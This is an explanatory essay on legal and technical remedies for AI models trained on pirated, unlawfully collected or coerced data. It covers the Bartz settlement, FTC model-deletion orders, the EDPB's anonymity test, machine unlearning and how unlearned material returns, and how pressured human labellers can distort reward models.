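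Anyone who cites *Bartz* as a reason to distrust Claude's answers is therefore using a ruling about permission to decide whether to trust them. The facts might still suggest that Anthropic was careless in other ways, but the record includes some evidence against this, since its engineers cleaned the texts, were able to remove duplicates, and chose books for their quality.

### The settlement

Alsup planned a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled first. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in four installments. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Several people have since appealed, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on Writer Beware,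 a blog for authors.

The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies. Many copies were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it came from LibGen or PiLiMi, had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and had a timely US copyright registration. The payment comes to about $3,100 per work before fees and costs, roughly four times the $750 statutory minimum for ordinary infringement. The statutory maximum is $150,000 per work, which would have exceeded $72 billion for the whole list. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. Unlike the exclusionary rule, the *Bartz* settlement paid the people who were wronged.

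Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies that came from them, within thirty days of final judgment, and certify the deletion in writing. Files that another legal duty required it to preserve were exempt. It could keep its scans of purchased books and all copies made from those scans.

The clause did not cover Books3. Alsup had earlier refused to certify a class for it because its poor metadata made titles hard to identify. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, note that before giving preliminary approval, Alsup asked the parties why Anthropic did not also have to delete its Books3 copies.

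### Whether the settlement affected any trained model

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or alter a model. One objector wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, a remedy regulators have used in privacy cases. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection because the request went beyond the scope of the settlement.

It is less clear whether any model was trained on the destroyed files. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released language models had any part of LibGen or PiLiMi in their training data. But Alsup had written in June 2025 that Anthropic used portions of both, and of Books3, to train various models. After the approval, Fortune ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), under a headline about pirated books "used to train Claude".

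Anthropic's statement and Alsup's account can both be true if Anthropic never released the models it trained on LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup also accepted the authors' version of disputed facts, as a judge must when the other side asks to win without a trial. Martínez-Olguín quoted Anthropic's statement but made no finding about it.

The statement also leaves out Books3 and concerns only what was in the training data. A released model could in principle have learned from the outputs of an unreleased one that had trained on pirated books, although nothing in the settlement documents suggests this happened.

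The duty to destroy copies probably does not extend to unreleased models, given the court's answer to the objector who wanted models deleted. One could argue that it does, because Alsup assumed that trained models contain compressed copies of books. If the duty does not cover models, Anthropic gave up the files but kept whatever its internal models had learned from them. Holmes refused to allow the government a similar advantage in *Silverthorne*.

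### Two other rulings on training data

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from LibGen and other pirate libraries. Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use, but he disagreed with Alsup about how to treat the source of the books and the harm to the market.

Chhabria thought that a court should judge the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and not as a separate use that needed its own justification. The pirate source could still matter, for instance if Meta's downloading had helped the pirate libraries survive, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did. A claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them remained undecided. The facts differed from those in *Bartz*, where Anthropic kept a permanent library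 for any purpose, but Chhabria's reasoning still conflicts with Alsup's doubts about piracy that serves only training.

Chhabria was much more worried than Alsup about harm to the market. He thought a model could flood the market with cheap competing books and so weaken the incentive to write, and he found the comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing because no child can produce work on that scale. He expected this harm to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the authors had hardly argued the point and offered no useful evidence for it. In his view, a developer that paid for every book could still lose, because the harm comes from what the model produces, not from how the developer got the books.

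The third case concerned ROSS Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of points of law in court opinions. A contractor with access to Westlaw used these headnotes to write memos, and ROSS trained its search engine on the memos. The ABA Journal reported that in February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it.

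ROSS appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a survey in The Rio Times, reported that the court rejected ROSS's fair use defense on September 29, 2026. The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, as Bibas had done.

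ROSS lost because it used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, so a developer can infringe without using a pirate library. The ROSS case does not settle whether a pirated source makes otherwise fair training unfair. Judges Alsup and Chhabria gave different answers, and *Bartz* settled before a trial on the pirated library.

### A poisonous-tree rule for AI models

An author suing for infringement must normally show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Mukherjee and Chang think this will become nearly impossible when models learn from other models. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated novels, filters recognizable passages out of its outputs, and uses the rest to train a second model, whose outputs train a third. The third model may have learned much from the novels, but no novelist can point to a passage that resembles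 her own. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering" and propose to adapt the poisonous-tree doctrine from criminal procedure to stop it.

Mukherjee and Chang's rule would apply only after a court had found that a first model's training infringed copyright and was not fair use. Their standard example is Bibas's decision in the ROSS case. It is less clear whether a model trained on Anthropic's pirated library would qualify. Mukherjee and Chang write that training is not fair use if it relies on pirated books kept permanently in a general library, citing *Bartz*. But Alsup held that the training was fair use and that only the library was not. Because the case settled, there is also no judgment of infringement for a later author to use. If courts adopted the proposal, developers would have even more reason to settle before a judge could rule against them.

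After such a finding, an author would have to show that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. The clearest cases are models trained starting from the first model's weights, models made by merging those weights with others, and models distilled from the first. A model would also qualify if a material portion of its training data came from the first model's outputs. If a model consists of separately trained components, a court could treat only the affected components as tainted. A company that fine-tunes a lawfully trained base model on its own licensed documents would ordinarily not be at risk.

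Mukherjee and Chang set no numerical threshold, and taint passes from each model to those principally derived from it. If every model in a line gets 60% of its training data from the one before, then very roughly 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, of what the fifth model learned comes from the first. The fifth model would probably still carry the presumption, because each model gets most of its data from the one before. A criminal court might by then find the connection attenuated. Mukherjee and Chang deliberately give little weight to the number of steps, because they think developers would add steps to hide infringement.

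Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, once an author has shown both the original infringement and the derivation, a court would presume that the later model is tainted. Under the federal rules of evidence, a presumption usually requires the other side only to produce some evidence against it. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and make the developer prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that its model is clean. They point to a similar provision in patent law, under which a manufacturer may have to prove that it did not use a patented process. In both situations, only the defendant has the records.

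This works best when the same company made both models, because a company generally cannot reargue an issue it has already lost. A different company that trained on the first model's outputs was not part of the earlier case, so it could presumably contest the original finding, and the rule would then be much less convenient for the author.

A developer could rebut the presumption in either of two ways:

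- It could show a clean lineage, with records of every dataset, the licenses for them, and the chain of earlier versions from which the model came.
- It could show that it had removed the taint, by retraining from scratch on clean data or by *unlearning*, a set of techniques for taking the influence of particular data out of a trained model. Independent auditors would have to verify the result.

Testing a model for signs of particular training data could support either defense but not prove it, because such tests have known error rates.

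If the developer failed, the court would choose a remedy in proportion to the harm. It might disable only the affected components, or bar use of the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It might instead order the developer to pay a royalty on future use or to give up past profits, except those the developer proves did not come from the infringement. The court would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases, such as willful and continued infringement or a taint that nobody can remove.

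### Lemley's warning

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned against applying the poisonous-tree doctrine to intellectual property in a 2017 article in the *Iowa Law Review*. In Mukherjee and Chang's summary, he worried that a strict rule could penalize valuable later products that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. He preferred to weigh the wrongdoer's state of mind, how likely anyone is to detect the infringement, and how much the final product contributes on its own.

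Mukherjee and Chang reply that none of Lemley's factors can be assessed for a long line of AI models. Intent is spread over many people and automated steps, copying is hard to detect in later generations, and nobody can say how much of a model's ability came from any single source. They would therefore apply the presumption to every principally derived model, without weighing the factors each time.

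The point about intent is weak because people decide which model's outputs to train on and leave records of those decisions. In *Bartz*, internal messages showed that Anthropic knew it was downloading pirated books. Detection is difficult, but Lemley already counts that as a factor, so it seems to be a reason to apply his test strictly rather than abandon it. Their best argument is that nobody can measure each source's contribution, but their "principally derived" test has much the same problem, since it requires a judge to estimate how much one model depends on another.

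Mukherjee and Chang regard a late-generation model as hiding an infringement that the author can no longer prove. But the model may contain no protected expression, only facts, grammar and general storytelling techniques, which copyright leaves free for anyone to use. In that case, the author has lost nothing the law protects from the later model, and the presumption would punish the kind of product Lemley wanted to spare. Mukherjee and Chang allow a developer to escape the presumption by proving a clean lineage, but not by proving that its model took nothing protected from a tainted one.

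A court could adopt only the more persuasive half of the proposal. After finding infringement, it could require the developers of later models to produce their training records, which authors cannot get any other way. Authors would still have to show that a later model had copied protected expression. The records would also be useful outside copyright, for example to a hospital that wants to know what a model was trained on before relying on it.

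## Unlawfully collected personal data and orders to delete models

The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not to delete its models. In several privacy cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models as well. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, from the legal term for giving up a wrongful gain. European regulators can also order a company to erase a model, but they consider milder measures first, and the decision depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data.

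### Four FTC orders

The best-known orders responded to quite different wrongs.

| Order | What the FTC objected to | Where the wrong lay |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | The political consultancy obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz, after users were falsely assured that it would not take identifying details | Collection |
| Everalbum (2021) | The company misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Use and retention |
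| WW/Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss service gathered children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Collection |
| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and took no reasonable precautions | Use and the system's errors |

All four orders covered algorithms or models derived from the data. Only the Rite Aid case depended on how a system behaved, because false matches led staff to confront innocent customers. The other three orders would have applied even to a model that made no mistakes.

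### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the company added a feature in February 2017 that grouped photos by the faces in them. It turned face recognition on for every user of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted the feature, and in April 2019 it asked everyone else. About 300,000 people answered, and roughly a quarter of them said no. For much of the time between May 2018 and April 2019, a help page told users that they gave permission for face recognition by turning it on, although most of them had no setting to control it.

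Everalbum was also building its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it assembled four training sets, each combining faces from users' photos with faces from public collections. It tested and discarded the technology it built from the first two. It submitted the technology from the third to a US government institute for accuracy tests. For the fourth, it took users' faces only from those who had switched face recognition on or clicked "Yes" when asked. Everalbum used the resulting technology in the app and in products it sold to businesses for security, access control and payments.

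The FTC brought two charges of deception against Everalbum. The first concerned its claim that face recognition was off until a user turned it on. The second concerned its promise to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts. About 36,000 users had closed their accounts since January 2017, and Everalbum deleted none of their photos until at least October 2019. Neither charge was about training, although the law firm Perkins Coie observed that the complaint suggests Everalbum trained its technology on improperly obtained data. The photos from closed accounts probably contributed little to the models, because Everalbum excluded accounts that were already closed when it compiled a training set.

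The remedy was much broader than the charges. Under the settlement the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and all *face embeddings* (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly consented. It also had to delete any face recognition model it had developed with users' photos. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order's definition, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. This definition included the model in commercial use, even though it had been trained only on data from users who had opted in. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

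FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement that the World Privacy Forum quotes. He described the forfeited technologies as "enhanced by any improperly obtained photos". That description fits the first three training sets better than the fourth. A defender of the order could reply that the pop-up asked users only about albums of themselves and their friends, and that users who wanted organized albums had not agreed to help build a security product. The friends in the photos had not agreed to anything. Both are good reasons to doubt the consent, but the FTC did not charge Everalbum on either ground.

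### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC has recently become more reluctant to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that under former chair Lina Khan the agency often required companies, including General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon, to delete data and algorithms. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. The same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion and no payment.

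In 2014, OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company. Clarifai's founder had asked for them, and some OkCupid executives were Clarifai investors at the time. The FTC said OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by sharing the data, but did not accuse Clarifai of anything. *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Clarifai nonetheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them.

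Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. By then nearly twelve years had passed since the transfer. Deletion this late still protects the people in the photos, but it takes away very little of Clarifai's gain, because a face recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value in 2026 and deleting it could not recover whatever Clarifai had already earned from it.

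### When a model still holds personal data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organization that decides why and how to use such data, called a *controller*, needs a legal basis, such as consent or a *legitimate interest* that is not outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what the consequences are for a model if its developer had no legal basis for using the training data. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

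Much of the answer depends on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. It regards a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk of somebody extracting that person's data from the model itself and an insignificant risk of somebody obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so they may be stricter about a model that anyone can download than about one that only employees can reach. A model fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice can never be anonymous.

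The Hamburg data protection commissioner had earlier argued that large language models do not store personal data. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the EDPB's opinion does not mention that view. The board preferred that regulators examine each model.

This examination would give the same result for the two developers with identical files, provided the same people had access to both models. The developers differ in whether they had a legal basis, and the EDPB considers the consequences in three scenarios.

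In the simplest case, a developer unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data, then runs the model itself. If a regulator orders the developer to delete that data, the developer can no longer use it in the model. Without such an order, the regulator must decide whether training and running the model had separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest has a harder case, because the regulator must consider the unlawful training when it weighs the risks to people and what they could have expected.

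In another scenario, one organization develops the model and another runs it. Suppose a bank licenses a model from a vendor that scraped people's financial records without a legal basis. The bank is responsible for its own use, and the regulator should consider whether it made an "appropriate assessment" of how the vendor developed the model. The bank should check whether the data came from an improper source, such as a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. It must check more closely if running the model creates serious risks for the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that this declaration may not be conclusive. The board also does not promise that a careful bank will be cleared if its assessment turns out to be wrong.

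In the last scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. If customers later enter personal data into the model, the GDPR covers that data, but regulators assess its use without regard to the unlawful training. They may still take measures against the original training.

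Those measures range from a fine or a temporary restriction to erasing the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that is impossible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. It can consider the gravity of the infringement, the risks to people, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether the developer could retrain the model. The Everalbum order was much stricter, since any contribution from users' biometric data was enough to require a model's deletion. National law can also be stricter than the EDPB's approach. The board notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in violation of the rules, which is close to an exclusionary rule for personal data.

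### CRIF and AZ Direct

MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* traces an Austrian dispute over personal data that one company passed to another. The privacy organization noyb started the proceedings, which did not concern AI. AZ Direct, an address publisher in the Bertelsmann group, was allowed to share people's names, addresses and dates of birth only for advertising. The credit agency CRIF obtained this data from AZ Direct, used it to calculate credit scores, and sold the scores without those people's knowledge.

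In March 2023 the Austrian data protection authority ruled against CRIF. It reasoned that CRIF could not lawfully process the data because AZ Direct had no right to pass it on for this purpose. On this view, a recipient of unlawfully shared data can never use it lawfully, even if the recipient has its own legal basis. The authority built on earlier rulings by Austria's high administrative court.

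On appeal, the Federal Administrative Court did not follow this reasoning. It examined each company's conduct separately and found that both had broken the law. AZ Direct had passed on data for a purpose it had no authority to serve. CRIF had no legal basis for processing the data, and the court reached that finding without relying on AZ Direct's violation.

CRIF was at fault under either approach. The two would lead to different results only if the recipient had a valid legal basis of its own. Suppose a hospital receives patients' addresses from a broker that had no right to sell them, and needs them to warn those patients about a faulty implant. Under the regulator's approach, the broker's violation would bar the hospital from using the addresses. Under the court's approach, the hospital could argue that the need to warn patients gives it a legal basis.

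MediaLaws finds the same approach in the EDPB's opinion and in guidance that Germany's federal data protection commissioner issued in December 2025. Judging each company separately seems the better rule for AI models, which often pass from one company to another. Under a strict cascade, one bad source would put a model permanently off limits to everyone, even a user who could not have known about it. But the separate approach also tempts companies not to ask where a model came from. The duty to make an appropriate assessment is meant to remove that temptation, but it will work only if regulators penalize companies that skip the assessment.

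### Removing the effect of data

Deleting a training file does not change a model already trained on it. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to remove the file's effects from the model.

The most reliable way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. The developer must then pay for training again, which is impractical if deletion requests keep coming in. Retraining also causes problems for people who built software around the old model, because even a second run on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently enough to break their systems.

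A developer can prepare for deletion by splitting the data into separate parts, or *shards*, and training a small model on each. The product combines the small models' answers. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains or drops only the model whose shard contained it. Achille and colleagues show that methods of this kind can reduce the work to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the product makes more errors because each small model learns from less data.

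How the developer divides the data affects how much of the model must be retrained to remove a user's data. If a user has 200 photos and the developer scatters them at random over 20 shards, the chance that a particular shard gets none of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The developer would almost certainly have to retrain everything to remove that one user. Keeping each user's photos together solves this problem, but it would not have helped Everalbum much, because about 75,000 people told the company to turn face recognition off, and they would have been spread over every shard. Putting all the doubtful data in one shard works better if the developer knows in advance which data is doubtful.

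*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the finished model's weights. A simple version, *gradient ascent*, runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Other versions estimate how much each example affected the weights and try to subtract that effect. These estimates become unreliable in large networks, and the developer cannot be sure the influence is gone.

*Differential privacy* limits the influence of each record from the start, by adding random noise during training. Let M be the training procedure, which is random, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

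P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both close to zero, the developer is nearly as likely to get any given kind of model with the record as without it. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, and that without a woman's record there is a 1% chance of getting a model that reveals her address. With her record, the chance is at most about 1.1%.

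The same inequality can define successful unlearning, with the output of the unlearning procedure in place of M(D) and a model retrained without the data in place of M(D′). The inequality must hold in both directions, so that outcomes one kind of model almost never produces are also rare for the other.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. If the woman has 50 photos in the data, the factor e^0.1 applies 50 times and becomes e^5, or about 148. The upper limit on the chance of revealing her address is then more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts that chance. A developer can treat all of one person's records as a single unit, but it must know before training which records belong together. The noise also tends to lower accuracy for rare cases and under-represented groups, because the model has few examples of them and can't learn much from any single example.

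Differential privacy protects individuals, but it does not remove what a developer gains from the whole dataset. A company could take a million people's medical records without consent and train a model that depends very little on any one person's records. If the model qualified as anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its operation, even though all of its usefulness came from records the company had no right to use.

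### Whether unlearned material comes back

Approximate unlearning takes the least computation of these methods for a model that already exists, so researchers have tested whether the supposedly removed material can return. In many tests it does, sometimes after steps a user might take for unrelated reasons.

One such step is further fine-tuning. *DurableUn* (2026) tested this by training models that had undergone unlearning for 50 steps on 200 samples from an unrelated public dataset. The score on the forgotten material rose from 0.028 to 0.436 for gradient ascent, and from 0.011 to 0.222 and from 0.037 to 0.113 for two other established methods, while the paper's own method ended at zero.

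The form of the new training text may matter more than its subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but training on text about the same people in a different format did not. A company that removed facts about its customers from a model might therefore restore those facts by fine-tuning the model on similarly worded questions about other people.

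Another ordinary step is *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a newer method against quantization to 4 bits per weight. After quantization, the model's scores for remembering the removed material fell slightly on a collection of books. On news articles, its score for verbatim recall rose 4.69 points to 5.79, and its score for knowledge of the content rose 9.43 points to 28.80.

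Information a model has supposedly forgotten can sometimes be recovered without changing its weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning can work by turning a model's attention away from certain key words in a question. Emphasizing those words in the prompt brought back some of the supposedly forgotten answers.

A good score right after unlearning can even be a bad sign. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that 16 unlearned versions of four models regained more than five percentage points of accuracy after relearning. On three of the four models, accuracy recovered most with the methods that had looked best before relearning.

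A model can recover accuracy on a forgotten topic even if the old knowledge was not still there. In one case in the same tests, unlearning had damaged a model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%, about what guessing would get on four-option questions. Relearning raised this to 55% and also raised accuracy on the forgotten topic by about 17 points. The researchers concluded that they had partly repaired a broken model rather than uncovered hidden knowledge.

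*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a comparison to address this difficulty. A tester gives the same extra training, which must not include the test questions, to the unlearned model and to a reference model that never saw the removed data. If the unlearned model consistently learns the material faster than the reference model, it has probably kept something from the removed data. A high final score alone is little evidence of this, since any model can learn the material with enough training.

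Some newer unlearning methods are much harder to reverse. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget five topics, retrained it on two of them, and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 retraining steps and 9 after 1,000. Quantization restored none of the forgotten knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another method that resists relearning better than several common ones, but not as well as retraining from scratch.

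These results matter for the EDPB's test of anonymity. If anyone can download a model, the means people are reasonably likely to use surely include compressing it or fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples, so a developer that relied on one of the weaker methods would have trouble showing that the model is anonymous. If outsiders can only send prompts, the developer has a better case but would still need to rule out recovery through prompts. A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, which is not a concern after full retraining.

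### Deletion as a remedy

Deleting the model avoids all these technical doubts. A deleted model cannot leak an address, and the regulator does not have to estimate how much of its ability came from the wrongly used data. Deletion also takes the product away from the offending company, which should deter others. This matters most where a regulator has few other sanctions. Reuters reported that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid. European regulators can impose large fines, so they can let a company keep an anonymous model and still make the violation expensive.

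But the severity of the punishment depends on the value of the model, which may have little to do with the seriousness of the wrong. Suppose a hospital group trains a model to detect tumors using a million scans, 2,000 of which came from patients who had refused consent. The model is accurate and reveals nothing about anyone. Deleting it would deprive later patients of its benefit, even though 99.8% of the scans came from willing patients. A company that built a useless model entirely from stolen records would lose almost nothing under the same order.

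The hospital group should usually have to retrain the model without the 2,000 scans. That would leave it with roughly the model it could have built lawfully, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied much the same standard to police evidence in *Nix*. Paying for a second training run would itself be a penalty. The group could keep the old model running for patients' sake until the new one was ready, as long as nobody could extract the scans from it.

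Deleting a model is easier to justify when most of its training data was wrongly obtained, because little would remain to retrain on. It is also easier to justify when the model outputs personal information and the developer cannot prevent this. Deletion is also justified when a company broke the law deliberately and would treat the cost of retraining as a business expense.

Everalbum is a harder case because its commercial model was trained on public collections and on photos from users who had clicked "Yes", though to a question about photo albums. The FTC could have let the company keep the model if it clearly asked those users for permission to train on their photos and retrained the model without the photos of those who refused. That remedy would have addressed the weakness in the consent, but it would also have let Everalbum keep much of what it gained by not asking properly.

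## Reward models built on coerced or leaked human judgements

People produce preference labels to order, often for a company that can drop them at any moment, and the way that company treats them can change the labels they give. Books and photographs exist before an AI developer takes them, so taking them wrongfully usually doesn't change their content. If someone steals labels that workers have already finished, the workers' judgments may likewise be perfectly good.

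### From preference labels to a score

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors judge answers for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, then rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. A developer can turn ratings like these into preference labels by treating the higher-rated of two answers as the preferred one.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for connecting scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons:

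P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of all people will prefer A. If A's score is higher by 1.39, it predicts that 80% will. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

At the start of training, the reward model's scores mean very little. For each label, the program adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choice more probable, and it adjusts them most when the model had given that choice a low probability. If many people compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A, A's score minus the other answer's score settles at ln(p/(1 − p)), where the predicted probability of choosing A equals p.

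The developer then trains the language model against these scores. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A small β means a weak penalty, so the scores have more influence on the finished model.

### Random labels and slanted labels

Suppose 80% of people, judging freely, prefer answer A, but the workers are so rushed that they choose at random for 40% of the labels. The share recorded for A is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The reward model still ranks A first, but the learned reward gap between the answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

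Suppose instead that 40% of the labels follow what a supervisor rewards, and the supervisor always rewards B. The share recorded for A is 0.6 × 80% = 48%. The gap becomes −0.08, so the ranking reverses even though 80% of people prefer A.

The table continues the example through the second stage of training, assuming the language model was at first equally likely to give either answer.

| Labels (invented numbers) | Share choosing A | Learned gap | Chance of A after training, β = 0.5 | Chance of A after training, β = 0.1 |
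|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 40% random | 68% | 0.75 | 82% | 99.95% |
| 40% always B | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | 31% |

With the weaker penalty, random labels do almost no damage, but slanted labels do more. Collecting more data has a similar effect. A developer whose labels contain random noise can be as sure which answer people prefer as it would be without the noise if it collects roughly four times as many labels, while collecting more slanted labels only makes it surer of the wrong answer.

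A ranking is easier to reverse when people agree less strongly. If 80% of labelers prefer A, a supervisor who favors B must dictate more than 37.5% of the labels to reverse the ranking. If only 55% prefer A, dictating a little over 9% is enough. Pressure is therefore most dangerous on close calls, where developers presumably need human judgment most.

A real reward model also has to score answers that no worker has seen, using features that the preferred answers share. If supervisors reward workers for choosing confident answers about medicines, the model may learn to score confident answers highly on other subjects too, whereas random labels contain no such pattern to learn.

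Checking whether workers agree is a poor safeguard. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Honest people differ that often, so some disagreement doesn't mean workers were careless. Perfect agreement might even be a bad sign, because workers who all follow the same supervisor will agree completely.

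### Coercion, low pay and distress

Reports on data work often group together coercion, low pay and distress, which affect labels in different ways. Coercion means making a person work, or give a particular answer, by threatening something worse. Low pay can be exploitative even when a worker is free to refuse it. Distress is harm caused by the work itself, for example by reading descriptions of torture all day.

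An employer can force people to label data without caring which labels they choose, or can leave them free to quit but punish them for choosing the "wrong" label. Only the second is much like the police pressure behind a coerced confession, because it targets the answer. Forcing people to work is also a serious wrong, but it need not make the labels inaccurate.

The best-known case of distressing data work comes from Kenya. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, published in Time, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI began sending passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labeled the passages for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, although OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Three workers said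 Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

The Sama workers labelled passages by the kinds of harmful content they contained, not by preference, and OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text. The reporting supports complaints of low pay and distress, but it does not show that Sama pushed workers toward false labels. Their pay depended partly on targets for accuracy, which would have encouraged careful work, and for speed, which may have discouraged it. Nobody has published a comparison showing which target mattered more.

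In Finland, prisoners have labelled text to train AI. Chen (2019), in The Verge's *Inmates in Finland Are Training AI as Part of Prison Labor*, described prisoners who classified Finnish business articles for the startup Vainu, for instance by deciding whether "apple" meant the fruit or the company. For Wired's *These Prisoners Are Training AI*, Meaker (2023) visited a women's prison in Hämeenlinna, where one woman answered questions about construction texts for €1.54 an hour to help the startup Metroc build a search engine for building projects.

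A prisoner's consent is questionable because prisoners have so few alternatives. But nobody involved had an obvious reason to want a particular answer about the word "apple", and the texts were dull rather than disturbing, so the labels might well be as accurate as a well-paid office worker's. The stronger objections to the arrangement concern the prisoners' freedom and pay, since the published accounts give little reason to doubt their answers.

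### Contractors in 2025 and 2026

More recent reporting covers professionally trained people who work from home. Many find projects through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits writers, doctors, lawyers and other specialists to make training data for AI developers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, describes one such worker, whom it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. Mercor required her to install monitoring software on her computer. She wrote example user questions, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Her managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

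Katya liked the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. She had been saving for an apartment deposit. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake. Most of the workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

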